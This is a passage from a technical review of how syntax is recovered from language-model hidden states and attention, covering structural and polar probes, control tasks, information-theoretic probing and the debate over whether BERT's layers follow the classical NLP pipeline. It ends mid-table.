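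The design avoids one problem with attention in transformers. A separate encoder turns each sentence into a vector without seeing the others, so a weight on a sentence applies to that sentence alone. The weight still does not show how strongly, or in which direction, the sentence affected the prediction.

Pawar and colleagues knew of the 2019 debate and tested their explanations by deleting sentences from the case. The necessity factor is the share of predictions that disappear when the system reads the case without the highlighted sentences. The sufficiency factor is the share that remain when it reads only those sentences.

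| Dataset | Predictions | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian criminal cases, 100 sections of the penal code | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

In the human rights cases, almost 88% of predictions would have been the same without the sentences offered as the reason. Pawar and colleagues think this is because the case descriptions are long and repetitive, so other sentences contain the same facts. The high sufficiency figure fits that explanation, but it would also fit a system that predicts a common article from almost any sentence in the case. The evaluation does not test removing or keeping the same number of random sentences, which would help distinguish these explanations.

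## Parse trees recovered by probes

Hidden states, unlike attention weights, don't include a number for every pair of words, so researchers who look for grammar in them usually train a probe. They run sentences through a trained language model, save the hidden states, and train the probe to predict a property that linguists have already marked in those sentences. The language model stays frozen, so the labels don't affect it.

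The simplest probe for parts of speech is linear:

$$p(\text{tag} \mid h_i) = \text{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

Training adjusts only the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. If the trained probe tags new sentences correctly, parts of speech are decodable from the hidden states. Recovering a parse tree requires a different kind of probe, because a tree connects all the words of a sentence while a tag belongs to a single word.

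### Tree distance as vector distance

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "the dog chased cats", "the" depends on "dog", and "dog" and "cats" both depend on "chased". The six distances below are enough to rebuild the tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. The probe predictions in the last column are invented.

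| Pair | Links in the tree | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| the – dog | 1 | 1.1 |
| the – chased | 2 | 2.3 |
| the – cats | 3 | 2.8 |
| dog – chased | 1 | 1.4 |
| dog – cats | 2 | 1.6 |
| chased – cats | 1 | 1.9 |

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain such distances. A hidden state carries much more than grammar, so their structural probe first multiplies it by a matrix $B$, which can keep some directions of the space and discard others. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared length of $B(h_i - h_j)$, and training looks for the matrix that brings the predictions closest to the true distances:

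$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i^\ell - h_j^\ell) \rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

Here $d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j)$ is the number of links between the two words in the tree of sentence $\ell$, and $|s_\ell|$ is the sentence's length. A single matrix has to work for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but left the reason open. Geometry probably explains part of it. If three words depend on the same verb, each pair of them is two links apart. With plain distances, the verb would have to lie halfway between every pair, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, each link can be a unit step perpendicular to all the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. For example, the squared distances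 between the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) match all six tree distances in "the dog chased cats".

To turn predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to add the shortest links first and skip any that would close a loop. With the predictions above, this adds the–dog (1.1), dog–chased (1.4) and dog–cats (1.6), and then every word is connected. The resulting tree wrongly attaches "cats" to "dog" instead of "chased".

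The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that the predicted tree contains. Here the tree has two of the three true links, so its UUAS is 67%. The score does not measure which word depends on the other or what the relation is, so even a perfect score does not show that the tree distinguishes the chaser from the chased.

Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to recover the missing direction of each link. It makes the squared length of $Bh_i$ approximate the word's depth in the tree, which is 0 for "chased", 1 for "dog" and "cats", and 2 for "the". When two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other.

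### Scores against baselines

The first tests used newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. Hewitt and Manning probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and BERT. The last column shows how often the depth probe identified the root of the sentence, the word that depends on no other.

| Input to the probe | UUAS | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
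| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted by nearness | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent network on those vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The first row shows that about half of all links join neighbouring words. In "the dog chased cats" all three do, so a rule that links each word to the next would score 100% without using any grammar. But even if BERT-large got every neighbouring link right, it would still need to get about two-thirds of the longer ones right to score 82.5.

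The untrained network is the most informative baseline for ELMo. Its recurrent layer is the same size as ELMo's but has random parameters, and the probe received the same training on both networks. The 17-point difference therefore comes from what ELMo learned by predicting words.

The trees can also be recovered from relatively few dimensions. Hidden states in ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024 entries, but letting $B$ keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the trees. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes later work that used one matrix to recover tree distances in many languages from multilingual BERT. It also cites a comparison of two annotation schemes that link some words differently. BERT and ELMo scored higher with one scheme than the other in most languages, so UUAS partly measures how well a model fits the linguists' conventions.

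Nothing requires a network to store trees in a form that a linear map can reach. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix $B$ but changed the distance to

$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. The number of learned parameters stayed the same. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the UUAS rose in all six languages they tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. Two other non-linear distances did not help consistently, so flexibility alone does not explain the gain. White and colleagues point out that the successful formula resembles the way attention compares two vectors. It also levels off for distant words, which favours the short distances that UUAS depends on. In English, its correlation with the full set of tree distances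 fell slightly, from 0.738 to 0.721.

### Attention heads that track grammatical relations

Some grammatical links are visible in BERT's attention without any trained probe. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 attention heads, treating the word that each word attended to most as the head's prediction of a grammatical link. They tested links in both directions, reported the best head for each relation, and compared it with the best fixed rule, such as "always the next word".

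| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" and "dog" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "cats" and "chased" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | "her" and "dog" | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | "Berlin" and "in" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun in a compound | "bank" and "account" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | "dog" and "chased" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

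Individual heads specialize in particular relations. One finds direct objects well, but the best single head for all relations together is only eight points better than always choosing the next word. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) also found heads for some relations in BERT and its variant RoBERTa, but none that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

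Clark and colleagues then trained a small parser on the attention weights of all heads together. It estimates the probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$ as

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{k} w_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ji} \Big),$$

where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives from word $i$ to word $j$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are learned. This found the right word for 61% of words. When the coefficients could also depend on the two words themselves, the score rose to 77%. A parser with word vectors and distances but no attention weights reached 58%, and the 77% version fell to 30% with attention from a mostly untrained BERT.

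These results are compatible with the finding that attention weights often fail to explain a decision. Clark and colleagues studied what BERT had learned, and they consider it important to find a head that tracks grammatical objects, even if the model does not always use that head for a particular task.

### Adding the type and direction of links

The structural probe does not distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) extended it to a polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. The length of $B(h_i - h_j)$ still predicts whether two words are linked, and its direction predicts the type of link and which word depends on the other.

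Training adds a second term to the structural probe's loss $\mathcal{L}_S$. The term covers pairs of links $s$ and $s'$, where each link is the difference between the hidden states of its two words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_S + \lambda\, \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{s, s' \in \Omega} \Big( \cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\,t(s) = t(s')\,] \Big)^2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of link pairs, $t(s)$ is the type of link $s$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the types match and 0 otherwise. The term is smallest when links of the same type point the same way and links of different types are perpendicular. Averaging the training links of each type then gives a typical direction for that type.

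Suppose the typical direction for subjects is (1, 0) and for objects (0, 1), and that $B(h_{\text{chased}} - h_{\text{dog}})$ is (0.9, −0.2). Its cosine is 0.98 with the subject direction and −0.22 with the object direction, so the probe labels the link as a subject. The positive sign of 0.98 shows that "dog" depends on "chased". Subtracting the vectors in the opposite order would give −0.98, which indicates the same dependency.

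Diego-Simón and colleagues measured the share of links for which the words, type and direction were all right. At layer 16, the polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama 2 7B and 60.6% on Mistral 7B. On Llama 2, this was nearly twice the structural probe's score, while the two probes had about the same UUAS. In a set of nested sentences, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", the words of the main clause had almost the same arrangement as in "The book fascinates my teacher".

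A further test measured how well direction alone separates links of the same type from links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95% on trained models and 50% on a randomly initialised one, but the raw hidden states reached 80% without any probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this is probably because words of the same part of speech lie close together. A link between "the" and a noun is almost always a determiner link, so the probe's score may partly reflect the two words' parts of speech.

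### Control tasks

All these probes learned from human-made parses, so a high score might reflect what the probe learned from the labels rather than what was in the hidden states. A word can usually be identified from its hidden state, so a flexible probe could memorise each word's part of speech, for instance that "walk" is a verb, and tag most words correctly without using any grammatical information from the hidden states.

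Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured probes' ability to memorise by training them on labels with no linguistic meaning. In their control task for parts of speech, they gave every word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. For example, "walk" might always be an adjective and "dog" always a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

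They built a similar control for predicting which word each word depends on. They randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
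| Tags, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Links, bilinear (one matrix scores each pair) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Links, the same with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The linear and larger probes tagged almost equally well, but the larger one could memorise nearly everything. For links, the larger probe learned the meaningless rules slightly better than the real grammar. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer and penalising large parameters (weight decay) did. The larger probe also made errors of its own, such as tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two clues, the final "s" and the word being part of a name.

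Selectivity can also change which hidden states look best. Tagging from ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, only slightly better than the 96.3% from an untrained network. But selectivity was 31.4 for the ELMo layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity with the trained layer.

The control-task method assumes that the hidden states do not contain the random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. A probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on a control task for tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. If the hidden states identify each word, they already contain what the control task requires, so a high control score need not reflect the probe's own capacity.

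A control also can rule out only the shortcut it was designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help the model answer directly when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. To test for this, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale from 0 to 1.

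The structural probe has no selectivity score of this kind because, as White and colleagues explain, control tasks assign labels to single words, while tree reconstruction concerns the whole sentence. The probe performs poorly on baselines such as the untrained network, which is the evidence that it does not simply learn to parse.

### How much information, and how easy to extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding structure and learning it. They define the aim of probing as estimating how much information a hidden state $R$ contains about a label $T$:

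$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $H_q$ is the probe's average error, all measured in bits. The error cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so $H(T) - H_q$ is a lower bound on the information the hidden state contains about the label. If the initial uncertainty is 2 bits, a simple probe with an error of 0.5 shows that the hidden state contains at least 1.5 bits, and a complex probe with an error of 0.3 shows at least 1.7. The second estimate is closer to the true value, so on this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe, however complex.

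The same mathematics implies that BERT's hidden states contain no more information about a parse than the words themselves do, because the hidden states are computed from the words and processing cannot add information. The hidden states also contain no less information if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption. Even an untrained network could preserve all of this information, so its presence is almost no evidence of what a model has learned.

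Pimentel and colleagues instead compared BERT with a control that keeps only the identity of each word, so the difference between them is the information that comes from context. Context shows, for example, that "love" is a subject in "love is blind" and an object in "greed can blind love". They estimated that BERT had more information than the control about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. For dependency labels, BERT had more in all the languages, but by at most 12%. Most part-of-speech tags can be predicted from the word alone, so tagging is a weak test of how much grammar a model has learned.

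Mutual information does not measure how easily a probe can extract information, which is what matters in practice. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that information theory conflicts with ordinary intuitions about machine learning, because under it neither more training data nor further processing can make anything more informative. But a layer that turns words into an easily readable tree is useful even though it adds no information.

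In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed a measure that accounts for how easily a probe learns the labels. According to *Bird's Eye* (2021), they treat training a probe as teaching it to transmit the labels efficiently, and they measure the length of the message. The sender has the hidden states and the tags, while the receiver has only the hidden states. For a message that tags eight words using four equally likely tags, the first four words take 2 bits each, or 8 bits in total. Both sides then train the same probe on those four. If it gives each of the next four correct tags a probability of 0.8, they take $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$ bits each, and the whole message takes 9.3 bits instead of 16. Random tags for new words would still take 2 bits each. A probe that needs many examples before it succeeds therefore produces a long message, even if its final accuracy is high.

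### Sentences of invented words

A probe may be using information in the hidden states about what words mean rather than about grammar. In "the dog chases cats", the meanings of the words already suggest which of them belong together. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this clue. They trained probes on ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences where they had replaced many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had suitable endings. "The dog chases cats" might become "the blick slorps gands", with the same parse tree.

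The study tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with two probes. The first has the same form as the structural probe, but its training rewards correct trees directly. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. All three models still beat the baselines. BERT scored 20.4 points higher than word vectors with added position information.

The structural probe's advantage shrank further. For this probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances and compared it with a baseline that uses the most common tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 for a baseline that links each word to the next.

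So the probes relied partly on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack grammar, because a probe trained only on real words may have learned to use clues that invented words lack. Training on invented words as well would be a fairer test, but they had too few for that. They also warn that undirected, unlabelled trees are easy to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and types to the links raises the number to over a billion.

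### Word distance, depth and predictability

An average score doesn't show which links a probe gets wrong. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the structural and polar probes on ordinary English text and on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one difficulty at a time. The models were again Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large.

Word distance had the largest effect. Adverbs between subject and verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthen the link without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

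Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. In ordinary text, at a depth of 10, the probes did only about as well as distances between the raw hidden states, so training them had not helped. When one clause sat inside another, however, the probes did better on the innermost subject and verb, which were next to each other, than on the outer pairs, so nearness mattered more than depth.

A single prepositional phrase could cause an error. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". Errors were more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post that accompanied the original method, showed a few examples in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite several nouns between them. The larger test suggests those examples were not typical,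 although the problem was somewhat milder in BERT, whose attention runs in both directions.

How predictable a word was from its context had little effect. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that the probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. This need not contradict the results for invented words, because a real word in a surprising place still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, while an invented word's only clues are its ending and its neighbours.

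The probes still did far better overall than a baseline based on word distance. Their bias towards linking neighbouring words may come from the training data, where such links are the most common. It may also come from a non-linear encoding of the tree, or from real mistakes by the language models. One cannot tell from a wrong link in a recovered tree which of these caused it.

### The wider record

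In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on grammar in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the rest had mixed or negative results. Graichen and colleagues caution that positive results are more likely to be published, but still conclude that the models encode a substantial amount of syntax. The 85% is a share of studies, so a study whose probe narrowly beat a baseline can count as much as one whose probe beat it by a wide margin. Success rates also differed little between grammatical phenomena, even though the models' behaviour differed clearly. This is one reason to test separately whether probe scores predict behaviour.

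The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and languages. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, across all methods, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles and is included in 91%. In tests of model output, accuracy rose by about seven points with each step up a scale of a language's digital resources. Findings from English may therefore apply poorly to languages with less text and fewer tools.

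## Whether a model's layers follow the order of the old pipeline

In the old text-analysis pipeline, the tagger ran before the parser, and the parser ran before the tools for semantic roles and coreference. A transformer also works in a fixed sequence, since each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below. If tags became decodable in earlier layers than parses, and parses in earlier layers than semantic roles, the stack of layers would resemble the pipeline without being designed to. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported such an order in BERT.

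### Edge probing and two measures of depth

Tenney and colleagues compared the stages using edge probing, which turns every task into labelling a span of words or a pair of spans. In "The bank hired Anna Weber in Berlin because she speaks Polish", a named-entity probe receives the hidden states for "Anna Weber" and should output "person". A semantic-role probe receives those for "hired" and "in Berlin" and should output "place". A coreference probe receives those for "Anna Weber" and "she" and should predict that they refer to the same person. The classifier has the same design for every task, and BERT stays frozen.

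Each probe reads a mixture of all the layers up to some layer $\ell$, and it learns the proportions of the mixture during training:

$$m_i^{(\ell)} = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} s_k\, h_i^{(k)}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $k$, and layer 0 is the token's vector before the first layer. The numbers $a$ and the scale $\gamma$ are learned, and the weights $s_k$ sum to 1.

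The centre of gravity is the average layer according to these weights, in a probe that can read all $L$ layers:

$$E_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The expected layer comes from test scores instead. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

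An invented model with three layers shows how the two can differ.

| Layer | Weight in the full probe | Score with layers up to this one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The centre of gravity is $0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0$. The expected layer is $(0.20 + 0.16 + 0.06) / 0.30 = 1.4$. The full probe gives layer 3 the most weight, but two-thirds of the improvement had already come with layer 1. A task can therefore appear later in the model when measured by weights than when measured by gains.

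Both measures compress a whole profile into one number. If a probe gained 0.1 at layer 1, 0.1 at layer 11 and nothing in between, the expected layer would be 6, where the probe gained nothing. The expected layer also ignores whatever the probe could already predict from layer 0, which is a great deal for part-of-speech tags.

With these measures, Tenney and colleagues found tagging in the lower layers of BERT, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. This order held for averages over many examples, but individual sentences did not always follow it.

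### "He smoked Toronto"

Tenney and colleagues ran the series of probes on an example that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", meaning that a player beat a team from Toronto. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe's prediction had settled on "toronto" as the thing that was smoked. The entity probe's top label for "toronto" was at first a place, and it changed to an organisation between layers 3 and 7.

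In a pipeline, the entity recogniser would have assigned the label "place" before the role labeller started. The role labeller could have used that label, but could not have had it corrected. In BERT, the role became clear first and the entity label changed afterwards, probably because things that someone beats in the playoffs are usually teams. The probes show only the order of these changes, so the role may have caused the revision, or both may have followed from words such as "playoffs".

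In the sentence "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical", the probes' labels changed several times across the layers. The tag probe's label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity probe's label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The role probe began to label "china today" as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9. These revisions come in pipeline order, but each replaces an earlier answer that a pipeline would already have passed to the next stage.

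### Test data that change the order

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the reported results but disputed the interpretation. They suspected that some tasks seem to be processed in later layers because their test examples span more words, regardless of the kind of linguistic knowledge they need. They defined an example's context length as the distance from its first relevant token to its last. For an entity, this is the length of the name; for a dependency, it is roughly the length of the link.

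Suppose, with invented numbers, that parsing has an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while entity recognition has 4 and 7. Parsing is one layer earlier at either length. But if 80% of the parsing examples are long and only 10% of the entity examples are, the averages are 5.4 for parsing and 4.3 for entities, and parsing looks later. (This treats the overall figure as a simple average of the two groups.)

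In BERT-base, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than entity recognition within each range of span lengths that Slobodkin and colleagues tested. But the order would reverse in a test set where every dependency spanned nine or more tokens and every entity spanned three to five.

To compare tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ fairly, they gave both the same mix of lengths $c$:

$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \Big( E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1] \Big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

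In the invented example, this natural direct effect is one layer whichever mix is chosen. In the real data, giving the tasks the same mix widened one gap between two tasks more than fiftyfold, by 1.24 layers, narrowed another by 86%, or 0.73 of a layer, and reversed the order of some pairs.

Slobodkin and colleagues obtained 196 different orders of their seven tasks by allowing every possible mix of lengths for each task. In one of them, semantic roles come before named entities. The 196 are still only a small share of the 5,040 possible orders, and many of them occur only with test sets unlike any real text. But the published order depends partly on which sentences the annotators happened to label. The same objection probably applies to newer models, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that word distance had the largest effect on probe accuracy in Llama 2 and Mistral as well.

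Niu, Lu and Penn raised a broader objection in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). After accounting for token position, training round and random seed, they found no conclusive support for the pipeline-like separation. They still thought that BERT's structure was linguistically organised, but in a more complicated way than depth alone could explain. Training rounds and seeds matter because the mixing weights are part of the probe. If another run of the same probe gives different weights, a half-layer difference between two tasks may be weak evidence about BERT.

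### Tagging spread over many layers

The rough order holds when the language changes. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and the multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. On six Dutch datasets for tagging, parsing, named entities and coreference, they saw roughly the same progression in both models. The layers with the largest weights always came earlier in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one, so the depth of a task can vary even among models of the same design.

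They then looked inside a single stage, part-of-speech tagging, by training a separate probe on each layer of both models, 26 probes in all. On 85% of the test words, every probe chose the right tag, so the differences between layers come from the remaining 1,720 words.

On those words, the pattern across layers depended on the tag. Scores for most small, fixed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rose over the first six layers and then held. Scores for nouns levelled off early, while those for verbs improved for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives much more often in the second half of the network than in the first. The probes' best overall performance and largest weights fell in layers 5 to 9 of 12, later than one would expect for the first stage of a pipeline. De Vries and colleagues conclude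 that a neatly ordered pipeline does not quite describe the model.

### How a parse tree builds up

Parsing can also be broken down into parts. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe, which recovers trees from distances between hidden states, with the expected layer to give separate expected layers for different parts of the tree. In "The concert caused a major stir", the main frame consists of the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir". The local phrases contain the other links, such as the one between "major" and "stir".

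The data were 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, most of them used for training. In both sizes of BERT, the main frame had a higher expected layer than any of the local phrases, in all four sentence types tested. This order is bottom-up, as in a parser that finishes each phrase before attaching it to the verb. In GPT-2, phrases and frame appeared at nearly the same depth. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "concert" cannot contain anything about a verb that has not yet appeared. Measuring progress by layer alone therefore misses the progress it makes from word to word.

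The objection about context length applies here too. The two frame links in the concert sentence span an average of two words, while the phrase links span an average of 1.3. The comparison does not control for link length, so part of the bottom-up order may reflect short links becoming decodable before long ones. A human-built parser would have some of the same bias, but for BERT, an explanation based on link length is different from one based on phrases.

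*Derivational Probing* also relates this timing to errors in subject-verb agreement. It tested whether the models preferred sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where a noun stands between subject and verb, to versions with "avoids". BERT-base was right in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. In BERT-base's failures, the main frame tended to form too early, before the subject phrase was complete, while in BERT-large's it tended to form late. In one failure, the subject and verb were connected around layer 12, compared with layer 5 in a successful case.

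The study proposes that the best time to build the frame is between these extremes. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence is 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, with opposite patterns. Nobody shifted the timing to see whether the errors would disappear.

### Grammar and meaning in larger models

BERT dates from 2018 and has at most 24 layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied a simpler version of the question in DeepSeek-V3, a newer, much larger model with 671 billion parameters. They examined at which layers sentences with the same grammar, or the same meaning, have similar hidden states.

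For grammar, they paired sentences with the same sequence of part-of-speech tags, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For meaning, they paired sentences with paraphrases. They then checked whether sentences that were close neighbours at some layer had partners that were also close neighbours. Their score is 0 if the two sets of hidden states are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

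When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, the grammatical pairs scored above 0.7 at every layer. The paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high from the central layers almost to the end. Acevedo and colleagues say that their results partially confirm the pipeline. Meaning does seem to appear later than grammar, but it does not replace grammar.

A shared sequence of tags is also closer to tagging than to parsing, and parse trees may follow a different pattern across layers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that all 13 of its structural probes improved up to a plateau in the middle of the network and then declined moderately, with a peak UUAS of 0.56 to 0.67. If DeepSeek-V3 is similar, parse trees are easiest to recover from the same central layers where paraphrases are most alike.

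Acevedo and colleagues next tried to separate the two kinds of information. They averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same tag sequence, so that the differences in meaning would largely cancel, and called the result a syntactic centroid $S$. Averaging translations of a sentence into six languages gave a semantic centroid. They then subtracted from each sentence vector $X$ the part that lies along the centroid:

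$$X \perp S = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S$$

For example, removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The table shows the best score at any layer on two tests.

| Removed from the vectors | Tag sequence identified | Right paraphrase among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In these tests, grammar and meaning can be separated fairly cleanly. The separation is less clean on the neighbour score, because removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases noticeably less alike, especially in the central layers. Neither result shows whether the model needs grammar to work out meaning, as a pipeline's role labeller needs a parse, because Acevedo and colleagues edited vectors that the model had already computed, and no later layer processed the edited versions. Their sentences were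 also at most ten words long, so the findings provide little evidence about the long links that were central to the dispute over BERT.

### An order read from geometry

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) make a stronger claim for the pipeline in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. Penn also co-wrote the 2022 critique. The new study uses only the lengths of the token vectors in a text and the angles between them, which avoids the common complaint that a probe may itself learn the property it is supposed to find.

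For each token $u$ at a given layer, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the length of every token's vector $v$ from the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. If the line fits well, they call $u$ a magnet. The magnet is repelling if vectors that point the same way as $u$ tend to be short, and attracting if they tend to be long. Its strength is the $R^2$ of the fit, with a minus sign for repelling magnets.

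Liu and colleagues ran 100 paragraphs through BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models of one to three billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the early layers of all five, function words such as "the" and "to" were usually the repelling magnets. The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a content word reached 0.8. This correlation declined in deeper layers, and the magnets changed polarity. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from grammar to meaning.

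To test that reading, they fine-tuned BERT on tagging and on sentiment classification, then replaced the strong magnets at one layer with zeros. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of random tokens.

| Layer | Tokens zeroed | Tagging accuracy (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repelling magnets | 6.8 | 61.1 |
| 1 | Random | 74.0 | 77.9 |
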